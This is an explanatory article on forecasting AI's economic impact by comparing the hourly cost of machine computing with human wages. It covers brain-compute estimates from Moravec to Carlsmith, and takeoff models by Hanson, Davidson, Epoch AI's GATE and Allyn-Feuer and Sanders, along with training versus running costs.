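# Comparing the cost of machine labor with human wages to forecast AI's economic impact

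## The comparison between machine cost and wages

The comparison between machine cost and wages is used to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will begin to replace human labor on a large scale. The hourly cost of human labor has tended to rise, while the price of an hour of computing has fallen steeply since the 1940s. If a computer could do a person's job, an hour of its work would eventually cost less than an hour of the person's, and employers would have a reason to switch. In the 1990s, roboticists and futurists were calculating when this would happen, and the comparison is still part of some takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI capability or economic output grows as machines take over human work.

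In its oldest form the method fits on one line:

> hourly machine cost = price of one FLOP/s for an hour × FLOP/s needed to match a human brain

A FLOP/s is one arithmetic operation per second, such as an addition or a multiplication. Brain-equivalent compute is the computing power that the forecaster judges equal to that of a human brain. The forecaster multiplies it by the hourly price of one FLOP/s and compares the resulting cost with an hourly wage. The crossing date is when the two are expected to be equal. Katja Grace (2015), writing for the research project AI Impacts, put the price of one FLOP/s at about $10⁻¹³ an hour, a tenth of a trillionth of a dollar. At that price, matching a brain of 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) FLOP/s would have cost 10¹⁵ × 10⁻¹³ = $100 an hour.

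### What each price includes

The formula includes inference cost, which is the cost of running a finished model on a piece of work. It leaves out training cost, the one-off cost of creating the model, during which computers repeatedly adjust it to fit large amounts of data. The distinction matters because a trained model is easy to copy, whereas an employer must train each new worker. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) expected robots to leave the factory already educated, because factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that fits in a robot, would do the learning.

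Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token rather than by the FLOP/s. A token is a unit of text of about three quarters of an English word, and companies charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. The inference cost of a task is the number of tokens multiplied by their price. Dividing this cost by what a person would charge for the same task gives a cost ratio, which is below one when the machine is cheaper. The token price depends on the compute rent, which is the market price of using computing hardware for an hour and the closest equivalent to the first term of the old formula.

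Wages are only part of what an employer pays for human labor. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) put the average cost of an hour's work in American private industry at $46.89 in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages and salaries and $14.07 was benefits such as paid leave. The total is the right figure to compare with the cost of a machine, since an employer who replaces a worker saves the benefits too. Using it also gives an earlier crossing date, because the machine's cost has less far to fall.

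The comparison also depends on which workers the machine is compared with. Grace and AI Impacts mostly used $100 an hour. In March 2024, the full cost of an hour's work was $34.91 at the median of the American wage scale and $88.96 at the 90th percentile (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2024). So $100 represents a highly paid professional, and a machine at that price would still be too expensive for most jobs.

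### How much computing is a brain?

Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers had already written programs that do something similar. He estimated that the retina detects edges and movements about a million times in each image and handles ten images a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

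Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue worked at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. The check is loose because nobody had measured that share.

In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected to scaling from retina to brain by volume. He argued that one should count neurons instead, and that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This smaller multiplier would lower the estimate of the brain's computing power, but Sandberg mistakenly concluded that Moravec's figure was 10 to 100 times too small. His second estimate, based on the signals passing between columns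 of cells in the cortex, was 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that volume was the better guide because evolution can as easily build one large neuron as two small ones, but conceded that the retina might do more or less computation per unit of volume than the rest of the brain.

In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* uses the rounder figure of 10¹⁶.

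Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimate the computing power needed for a more demanding aim, reproducing a particular brain in software. The estimate depends on how much detail the copy must keep. A model of neurons that fire and pass on signals needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Adding the electrical behavior of each cell raises this to 10²², and adding the chemistry of its metabolism raises it to 10²⁵. Participants in their workshop thought these were the three most plausible levels of detail.

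Much of the spread comes from this difference in aim. Moravec wanted programs that do what a brain does by any efficient means, and such programs can need far less computation than a copy of the brain. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts on how much computation would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. His main method multiplies the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's synapses each second by 1 to 100 operations per signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed below 10%.

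Carlsmith also revisited Moravec's estimate for the retina. The retina does much more than detect edges and motion, and recent neural networks that predict its output use roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith was very unsure of those numbers and gave them little weight, since the networks may use far more computing than the job requires. For an economic forecast, his question of how much computing a job requires is still the better one, because an employer needs the work done and doesn't need a faithful copy of anyone's neurons to do it.

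### From three dollars to a trillion

Grace applied the formula to the older estimates. This first required converting Moravec's estimate from MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, using a rule of thumb from Sandberg and Bostrom. Grace then assumed that the price of computing would keep falling tenfold every four years, as it had for the previous 25 years.

| Brain estimate | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
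|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, metabolism | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

The costs differ by a factor of more than 300 billion, but the dates fall within half a century of each other because the price of computing falls exponentially at a steady rate. Every tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only four years.

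FLOP/s may also be the wrong measure, because a brain moves signals around as well as processing them, and computers are often idle until data arrives. AI Impacts' *Costs of human-level hardware* therefore also priced the brain in traversed edges per second, which measures how fast a machine passes information between its parts. Brain-equivalent hardware cost between $4,700 and $170,000 an hour in 2015 on that measure. Moravec's $3 estimate looks much too low if communication limits the brain's performance.

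Grace and Moravec also differed by a factor of a thousand on what counts as affordable. Moravec thought that nobody would have a business reason to use human-like machines until they were cheaper than people, and he suggested a price of about $1,000 for the machine's "brain". The biggest computers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to use one as an artificial person when millions of inexpensive real people were available and scientists needed the computers for calculations that nothing else could do.

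Grace put the threshold for the price of hardware near $1 million. Hardware lasts about three years, or some 26,000 hours, so if it continuously replaces a person who earns $50 an hour, it does about $1.3 million worth of work. A machine at Moravec's threshold of $1,000 would cost 16 cents an hour over the same three years even if it worked only 40 hours a week, several hundred times less than it could earn. If hardware prices fall tenfold every four years, they will reach Grace's threshold twelve years before Moravec's.

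Grace's argument is stronger. Moravec's own figures in the commentary support it. He supposed there that a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a workstation with full support another $100,000, so a workstation with the power of a brain would already cost no more than the researcher's salary. His $1,000 makes more sense as a price at which robots become household goods. However, the million-dollar figure depends on the machine working day and night. At 40 hours a week, the same hardware does only about $310,000 worth of work in three years, so its cost would fall below wages later.

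### Working out the date

The waiting time follows from the gap between the two prices and the speed at which it closes:

> years to wait = log₁₀(machine cost ÷ wage) × years for a tenfold price fall

If the brain performs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, equivalent computing cost $100,000 an hour in 2015 and had to fall a thousandfold, to $100 an hour. That is three tenfold falls, which at four years each would take twelve years, until 2027.

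Two years later the four-year rate looked doubtful. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) examined graphics chips (GPUs), the cheapest source of computing at the time, and found a tenfold fall only every 10 to 16 years. The data were poor. They came from makers' claimed peak speeds and launch prices and from one benchmark company's records, and AI Impacts warned that its remaining errors probably leaned toward believable results. Both sets nonetheless agreed on a slower pace. Longer or later series fall in between, among them the record since the 1940s in AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) and the GPU data in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*. The same brain and the same wage then give these dates:

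| Years for a tenfold price fall | Basis | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Quarter century to 2015 | 2027 |
| 7.7 | FLOP/s per dollar since the 1940s | 2038 |
| 8.2 | Epoch AI's GPU data | about 2040 |
| 10 to 16 | GPUs, about 2011 to 2017 | 2045 to 2063 |

The choice of wage matters far less. Using $46.89 an hour, the average cost of American private-sector labor, instead of $100 delays the crossing by 1.3 years at the fast rate and by three to five years at the slow one.

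To account for all these uncertainties, AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) used ranges for the brain's computing power (1 to 34 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, estimated from communication speed), the current price of computing and the rate at which that price falls, but kept the wage at $100. The resulting dates for machine cost falling to the wage ranged from 14 years in the past to 41 years in the future. The paper's overall estimate was a 30% chance that this had already happened, 45% that it would happen by 2040 and 25% that it would happen later.

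Current prices allow a rough check of the forecasts. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and sold for about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. Spread over three years of constant use, as in Grace's calculation, that is about $1 an hour, so matching the 10¹⁸ FLOP/s estimate for the brain takes a thousand chips and costs $1,000 an hour. Renting them costs more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) implies $2,740 an hour in October 2026. With 2027 weeks away, the fast forecast will prove wrong. The slow rate was even further off, since it would have left the cost between $10,000 and $24,000 an hour in 2025. Part of the fall in cost comes from less precise arithmetic, since the H100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and hardware makers in 2015 usually rated their machines on longer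 ones. The purchase price also leaves out electricity and the rest of the server.

In 2025, $1,000 worth of an H100 provided about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, slightly more than Moravec's estimate for the human brain. His 1998 forecast that cheap machines of this power would appear in the 2020s was therefore accurate. The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005) records Kurzweil's prediction that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, about 260 times the H100 figure for 2025.

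### Cheap hardware and missing software

The comparison is right that cost matters to adoption. A machine that costs far more than a worker will rarely replace one, however capable it is. At October's rental prices, a machine running at 10²² FLOP/s would cost $27 million an hour. If human-level work needed that much computing, AI would not threaten the labor market for decades, and a forecaster who looked only at what the best machines can do would miss this. Moravec made the point in the commentary when he imagined ten researchers building a full AI on supercomputers that cost $10 million a year each. It might still be several years before anyone used the result, because few applications are worth that much.

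A low hardware price is much less informative than a high one. By Grace's figures, hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power became cheaper than a $100 worker in about 2009, but machines did not replace office workers. Grace allowed that the brain might run on simple principles, so that enough hardware and a little tinkering would reproduce it, or might depend on undiscovered algorithms that no affordable amount of hardware could replace. Most possibilities lie between these, and Grace claimed only that human-level AI is disproportionately likely to arrive when brain-scale hardware does. Each time the cost of such hardware falls below a given wage and human-level AI does not follow, that is evidence that hardware matters less than one thought, or that the brain's computing power is greater.

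The economist Robin Hanson challenged Moravec on this point in 1998. Moravec's evidence that AI improves in step with hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited progress there, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge. A trend drawn from those fields need not hold for the other problems. Moravec answered that computing power set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, but allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if researchers suddenly had plenty of it.

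Kurzweil also thought that hardware alone was not enough. He called the software of intelligence "even more critical", in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. Carlsmith made a modern version of the objection. Training uses computing power and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand, so a forecaster needs to ask when the hardware to train a system will become affordable, not just the hardware to run it.

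The crossing date is too early if the necessary software isn't ready by then. It is too late if programs use hardware more efficiently than the brain does, because machines can then undercut human workers before brain-equivalent compute is as cheap as human labor. AI Impacts added that large changes may come before machines can do everything a brain can.

The writer Dror Poleg keeps a current chart of the price of computing against the cost of American labor since 2010. The two lines separate dramatically, and Poleg warns beside them that the units are not equivalent in tasks, so that the gap does not measure whether machines can substitute for workers. To read a crossing date off such lines, one has to assume all of the following:

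- Software able to do the work exists by the time the hardware is cheap.
- Arithmetic speed limits the machine, and memory and communication do not.
- Somebody else has paid for training, or enough copies share the bill.
- The hardware is busy day and night.
- Computing keeps getting cheaper at the rate of the chosen period.
- An hour of brain-equivalent compute yields an hour's worth of usable human work.
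- No person has to instruct the machine, check its output or do the parts it cannot.
- Wages and compute rent stay on course while machines take over work.
- Employers switch as soon as the machine is cheaper, with no adoption lag.

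## How takeoff models turn the comparison into a date

A crossing date applies to one job. A forecast of economic change also needs the number of machine workers, the tasks they can do and the output they add. Most takeoff models go through some version of these steps:

1. Estimate the computing power available for running AI.
2. Divide it by the computing power that one worker's output requires, which gives the number of machine workers.
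3. Estimate the share of tasks that the machines can do.
4. Add the machine workers to the human ones on those tasks and calculate total output.
5. Reinvest part of the output in chips and research, which gives the next year's computing power.

The wage comparison can enter at the first step, because investors buy chips only if the chips earn back their cost. It can also enter at the third, because employers give a task to a machine only if the machine is cheaper than a worker. Where the comparison enters determines which errors affect the date. If a model assigns machines every task they can do, regardless of cost, even a large error in the running cost doesn't change the date.

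### Hanson's model

In 1998 Robin Hanson first circulated a growth model in which price alone decides when machines replace people. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, names no moment at which somebody invents machine intelligence. Computers gradually become able to do the same tasks more cheaply, and employers use them for more. The simplest version starts from an equation for total output:

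> Y = A · Lᵅ · Kᵝ · Mᵞ, where L = H + U

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labor, L, is the sum of human workers, H, and machines, U, that are intelligent enough to take a human job. Each exponent measures how strongly output responds to that input. With α = 0.25, for example, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.25%.

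In the equation, computers affect workers in two opposite ways. Ordinary computers multiply the value of labor, so adding more of them makes each worker more productive and raises wages. Intelligent machines are added to the human workforce, so each one competes with a person. Both kinds have the same price, P.

The wage comparison enters through the investor's choice of what to buy. Owning a computer for a year costs the interest on its price plus the value it loses as newer computers get cheaper:

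> yearly cost of a machine worker = P × (i + d)

Here i is the interest rate and d is the rate at which computer prices fall. While this cost is above the wage, nobody buys machine workers and U is zero. Competition sets the wage at what one more worker adds to output, αY/H, so wages rise along with output per person. Eventually the falling cost meets the rising wage, and from then on investors buy machine workers until the wage equals P × (i + d). If the interest rate is steady, wages must then fall as fast as computer prices.

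Suppose the interest rate is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. An average American worker costs an employer $46.89 an hour, or about $97,500 a year. A machine that does the same work is worth buying once its price falls to 97,500 ÷ (0.05 + 0.35), or about $245,000. If it runs day and night, it works as many hours as 4.2 employees and is worth buying at about $1 million, which is close to Grace's threshold.

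Hanson's equations also give the growth rate before and after machines start to take human jobs. With a for the growth of general technology and n for that of the population, they are:

> before: growth = (a + αn + γd) ÷ (1 − β − γ)
>
> after: growth = (a + (α + γ)d) ÷ (1 − β − α − γ)

Hanson chose values meant to be conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology growing 1% a year, population growing 1.5%, and computer prices halving every two years. With these values, growth before the change is (0.01 + 0.004 + 0.007) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3% a year. Afterwards it is (0.01 + 0.094) ÷ 0.23, or 45%, and world output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth jumps because labor, which used to grow only as fast as the population, now grows as fast as investors can buy ever cheaper computers.

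Chip prices have fallen more slowly than Hanson assumed. The formula gives growth of 37% a year if prices fall tenfold every 8.2 years, the rate in Epoch AI's GPU data, and 21% if the same fall takes 16 years. Other assumptions affect the result more. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, Hanson found that cutting labor's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241 shortened the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months.

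The simplest version has machines become suitable for every job at once. In a more realistic one, Hanson lines up all jobs by how much more productive a person is at them than a computer. Computers do the jobs up to a border, people do the rest, and the border moves as computers get cheaper. A person at the border who produces r times as much as a computer also earns r times as much as the computer costs:

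> wage = r × yearly cost of a computer

Suppose that people's advantage, r, is three times as large at the 75th-percentile job as at the 25th. By Hanson's calculation, machines could go from 25% to 75% of jobs in four years if computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows by 22% a year. Over those four years, the cost of a computer falls to a quarter while r triples, so the wage falls to three quarters of its old level, even as output per person more than doubles. Wages go on falling only if r has a ceiling, and they can keep rising if r rises steeply enough toward the last human jobs.

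To get a date from the model, a forecaster has to predict how P, the price of a machine that can do the job, will change over time. Hanson pointed out that hardware trends would make cheap brain-equivalent computers available around 2025. A separate extrapolation from the history of economic growth gave about the same year for the economy to start doubling every one or two years. Hardware matching Moravec's estimate of the brain did arrive on time, but the faster growth did not. P includes the price of software as well as hardware.

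### A crossing date for every task

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, states the wage rule more explicitly than Hanson and applies it task by task. A firm gives a task to a machine when

> machine rent ÷ machine output ≤ wage ÷ worker output

Dividing wages by output matters when wages differ widely. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth of what one in Seattle earns but also complete fewer accounts in a year, so the cost per account differs by much less than the wage.

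If machine costs fall at a steady rate, each task has a date when machines become as cheap as human workers. If costs halve every three years, a task for which machines are now ten times too expensive will reach that point in 3 × log₂(10), or about ten, years. A takeoff is the period in which tasks reach that point one after another, and its length is roughly the spread of task difficulty divided by the speed at which costs fall. Latham-Proença's central value for this length is 15 years, which at three years per halving would mean that the hardest tasks cost 32 times as much to do by machine as the easiest.

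Latham-Proença arrived at the 15 years by judgment, allowing a few years for AI research and software and roughly another decade for construction, power, logistics and regulation. Calculating the figure from the wage rule would have meant comparing machine costs across software, robots and the equipment around them, which seemed too uncertain, and measuring the difficulty of tasks, which seemed harder still. The wage rule therefore explains why automation would spread gradually but does not give a date, and the model does not cover when the takeoff would start.

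### Davidson's compute-centric model

In both of these models a task that no machine can do is simply a very expensive one. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats ability separately and makes it the main variable. The report, which Tom Davidson wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, measures ability by the effective compute of the largest training run so far:

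> effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

FLOP without the "/s" is a total number of operations, and Davidson counts better software as extra operations. Davidson's best guess is that AI trained with 10³² FLOP using 2020-quality software could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value. With 10³⁶ FLOP, it could do practically all of them as well as a human professional, which is Davidson's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

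These two levels are four orders of magnitude apart, so if the largest training run grows by half an order of magnitude each year, the takeoff lasts 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years. In the full model, AI also speeds up chip design, software research and the economic growth that pays for the next run, which shortens the best guess to five years. Davidson then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs. The median takeoff lasted three years, and the median year in which AI could take over all cognitive tasks was 2043.

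Under Davidson's rule, a task is automated only when AI can readily do it and there is enough computing power to cheaply replace the people who do it now. AI can "readily" do a task only if organizations would profit from making the necessary engineering and workflow changes, and could complete them within a year. In practice, the first condition sets the date, because Davidson found that a shortage of computing power for running AI rarely holds automation back.

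The size of the training run explains why. Chips that perform 10³⁶ operations in a year perform about 3 × 10²⁸ every second. Davidson estimates that running one AGI takes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so the same chips could run about 3 trillion of them. Davidson's own figure, with somewhat different assumptions, is about 10 trillion. Running each one would already cost less than the average hour of American labor. On fully used H100 chips, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s costs about $10 an hour at the 2025 purchase price and $27 at October 2026 rents.

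An error in the training estimate has a much larger effect. When Davidson lowered the median training requirement for AGI by a factor of 100,000, to about 10³¹ FLOP, the median date moved from 2043 to 2033. But a low training requirement also weakens the case for ignoring running costs. If training took only 10²⁸ FLOP and running an AGI still took 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the chips used for a year-long training run could run only about 30,000 AGIs. Davidson accepts that if the training requirement were lower still, there might be too few AGIs to speed up research much. People who expect AGI soon therefore have more reason to worry about running costs than people who expect it late.

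The last step is to estimate how automating tasks changes total output. If AI does half of all tasks and produces at least as much as people did there, people can move to the other half, and total output doubles. If there are far more AI workers than there were people, Davidson's best guess is that output rises up to eightfold, depending on how much the remaining human work limits it.

### GATE: feasible and worth the compute

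Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, keeps Davidson's link between training and ability but models running costs in more detail. It orders tasks from easiest to hardest. The share that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, reaching 100% at a level the user chooses. Machines do no tasks beyond the current limit, however cheap computing becomes.

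For each task within the limit, the number of machine workers is a simple quotient:

> digital workers on a task = compute assigned to it ÷ compute required per worker

The compute needed to perform a task grows exponentially with the task's difficulty. It also grows if the largest model has had less training than the task calls for, because the model can partly make up for the shortfall by reasoning longer or trying repeatedly. In one of Epoch AI's examples, running a model with up to 100 times the usual compute makes up for a tenfold shortfall in training, but the model still can't do tasks that need more training than that.

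Cost matters most for tasks that need this extra effort. If a fully trained model could do a job for $2 an hour, a model with a tenth of the training would cost $200 an hour. It could do the job but would be too expensive to replace most workers.

Epoch AI solves GATE from the viewpoint of a social planner, not an employer comparing that $200 with a wage. The planner is an imaginary decision-maker who controls the whole economy and tries to give households the most valuable consumption over time. It divides computing power between training and the various tasks, and automates a task only if the benefit justifies the compute. As in Davidson's rule, a task must be both feasible and worth automating, but in GATE, whether it is worth automating depends on what the compute could achieve elsewhere. In a competitive market without frictions, wages and compute rents would lead firms to a similar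 result.

The planner's path can be too fast as a forecast because the planner invests in research based on its full benefit, while a real company captures only part of that benefit. Epoch AI considers this a potentially large upward bias and offers an optional correction that lowers the planner's perceived return on research.

### A limit of $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made human cost an explicit condition in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote for an Open Philanthropy contest that defined AGI as something like AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". They set the limit at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. They estimated a 16% chance that running costs would fall below this limit by 2043, assuming developers had found the right algorithms and a way for AGI to learn faster than people.

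The 16% depends heavily on how much computing Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think a brain does. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought was probably enough. On H100 chips at their 2025 purchase price, Carlsmith's figure would cost $1 an hour and theirs would cost $100,000 to $1 million. At their figure, computing would have to become 4,000 to 40,000 times cheaper, but they expected hardware to improve by no more than about a factor of 100 in 15 years. Most of their 16% must therefore come from the possibility that AGI needs far less computing than a brain. They allowed for this by giving an 80% chance that the computing required is within a factor of 10,000 of their estimate, in either direction.

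The choice of wage again matters little. Raising the limit from $25 to the $46.89 average would move the crossing date only about two years earlier if costs follow the GPU price trend.

The cost condition is the least likely of ten steps, whose probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Treating it as certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged raises the product to only 2.5%, because the forecast also requires cheap and capable robots (60%), enough chips and power plants (46%) and no derailment by war (70%), among other things. The product should rise further, though, because the forecasters say that manufacturing enough chips is easy if AGI needs little computing, so whatever makes the $25 limit easy to reach should also raise the 46%.

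Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result, but replied that each of their estimates already assumes success at the earlier steps, and that the steps are general enough to cover different technical routes to AGI. Their forecast also sets a very high bar. AI that does most office work cheaply but cannot do physical work would not meet it, even though it would already cost less than the wages of a large part of the workforce.

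### Counting digital workers

Brain-equivalent compute is only one way to decide how much computing counts as a worker. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that its model GPT-5 was already able to do. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips for running models. Epoch AI assumed that these worked at 5% to 30% of their capacity and performed about 10²⁵ operations a day. (At such low use, a price based on fully busy chips understates the real cost by a factor of three to twenty.)

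GPT-5 needs roughly 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so 10²⁵ operations a day produce about 10 to 100 trillion tokens. Epoch AI also estimated about 20 trillion tokens a day from ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion daily messages. The combined median was 19 trillion.

Deciding how many tokens make a day's work was harder. One conversion uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute. Over eight hours this comes to about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would be a day's work for 80 million people. This conversion assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth as much as a token of human thinking.

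The other conversion uses tests by METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

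Epoch AI then divided the same computing power by 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per human brain and got about 100,000 workers. It described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the ratio is 70. Even this overstates the difference, because the calculation assumes a brain that runs 24 hours a day, while the token conversions assume a person who works eight. At eight hours a day, the computing power is enough for about 350,000 workers, and the difference falls to a factor of 20.

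| What counts as one worker | Needed per day | Workers from OpenAI's computing |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| GPT-5's token use on software tasks, 8 hours | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Brain of 10¹³ FLOP/s, 24 hours | 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 12 million |
| Brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 8 hours | 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 350,000 |
| Brain of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, 24 hours | 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | about 100,000 |
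| Brain of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 24 hours | 9 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1,200 |

The three brain sizes span the range from Carlsmith's main method. The low end of that range gives more workers than Epoch AI's median, so token counts and brain estimates don't necessarily contradict each other. But the gap does show that brain-equivalents are a poor unit for pricing work a model can already do. At the median of 7 million workers, an hour's work takes about as much computing as a computer running at 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s does in an hour. That rate is a twentieth of the 10¹⁵ estimate and not far from Moravec's 3 × 10¹³. Pricing this work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would put its crossing date almost 11 years too late if GPU prices follow their trend.

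For whole jobs, the token count misleads in the other direction. A brain-equivalent worker is assumed to do anything a person can, whereas Epoch AI's digital workers can do only what GPT-5 can. If a job includes tasks GPT-5 can't do, running the model for longer won't complete them, so a date based on its cheap tokens will be too early.

The number of digital workers also limits the economic effect, and an hourly price does not capture this limit. Epoch AI noted that the world's workforce is about two orders of magnitude larger than 7 million. Seven million digital workers would therefore not be enough to cause explosive growth, even if each could fully replace a person.

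Speed further complicates the count. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, was published in April 2025 with a supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The supplement projected that the leading AI company would use 6% of its computing in 2027 to run AI researchers. Dean based the number of copies on memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch stored data, because a model has to read its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes. The detailed forecast has 300,000 copies at the start of 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second by the end. The supplement's summary gives a higher figure for the end of the year, about 1 million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

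The company could also run fewer, faster copies. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, Dean calculated that 1,000 specialized chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Estimating the amount of work therefore requires knowing both the number of copies and their speed. Dean's 600,000 copies would produce about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2025. By the thinking-speed conversion, 22 trillion tokens a day is the work of more than 90 million people.

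Dean's forecast doesn't compare the cost of AI labor with wages. The company in the forecast runs AI researchers to speed up its research, and it limits them to 6% of its computing because running more would leave too little for their experiments, which use 35% by the end of 2027.

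## Training costs and running costs

The hourly cost of running an AI model is a marginal cost, meaning what one more hour of work adds to the bill once the model exists. It leaves out the training run, the experiments that came before it, the salaries of the people who designed the model and the effort of fitting it to a particular workplace. These are fixed costs, which stay the same however many hours the model works. Including them gives the average cost:

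> average cost per hour = running cost per hour + fixed cost ÷ hours of work served

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion. If the model does 100 million hours of work, about what 50,000 full-time employees do in a year, training adds $10 to the cost of each hour. If it does 10 billion hours, training adds 10 cents.

The number of hours a model works depends on how long it stays in use as well as on how many people use it. Training a model for $1 billion adds 50 cents to the cost of each hour if the model works a billion hours a year for two years, but $2 if a better model replaces it after six months. Models are now replaced about that quickly. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) examines the accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Models released in the six months before September earned more than 80% of the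 company's third-quarter revenue.

The cost of the final training run also understates the fixed cost. Epoch AI found that final runs took a small share of the R&D computing at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments, which the leading companies need because nobody has yet shown which ideas work. If the final run were a tenth of the total, the fixed cost in the example would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, and every hourly figure would be ten times as high.

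If a forecast leaves out fixed costs, its date for machine labor becoming cheaper than human labor will be too early. If fixed costs double the cost of an hour of machine labor, that date comes about two and a half years later at the pace of Epoch AI's GPU price trend.

### Using a model and creating one

A firm deciding whether to use an existing model can ignore what the developer spent on training. It compares the model's price plus its own setup costs with what it pays its workers. A forecaster predicting whether a model that can do the job will exist has to count training costs, because someone must be able to pay them and expect to earn the money back.

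The two answers can differ greatly. Running one of Davidson's AGIs would cost about $10 an hour at 2025 chip prices. H100 chips used constantly for three years provide about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, and the cost of the training run is calculated at that rate. The last column of the table assumes that the developer keeps the whole difference between that $10 and the average American labor cost of $46.89 an hour.

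| Operations needed for training | Cost at 2025 chip prices | Hours of work that would repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | $2.7 billion | about 70 million |
| 10³¹ | $2.7 trillion | about 70 billion |
| 10³⁶ | $270 quadrillion | about 7 quadrillion |

Davidson's best guess is the last row, which assumes software of 2020 quality. Nobody could pay for the training with that software and those chips, though better software would lower the cost. A forecaster who looked only at the $10 running cost would expect AGI decades before anyone could afford to create it. In the first row, doing 35,000 full-time jobs for a year would repay the training cost, so the running cost is a reasonable guide.

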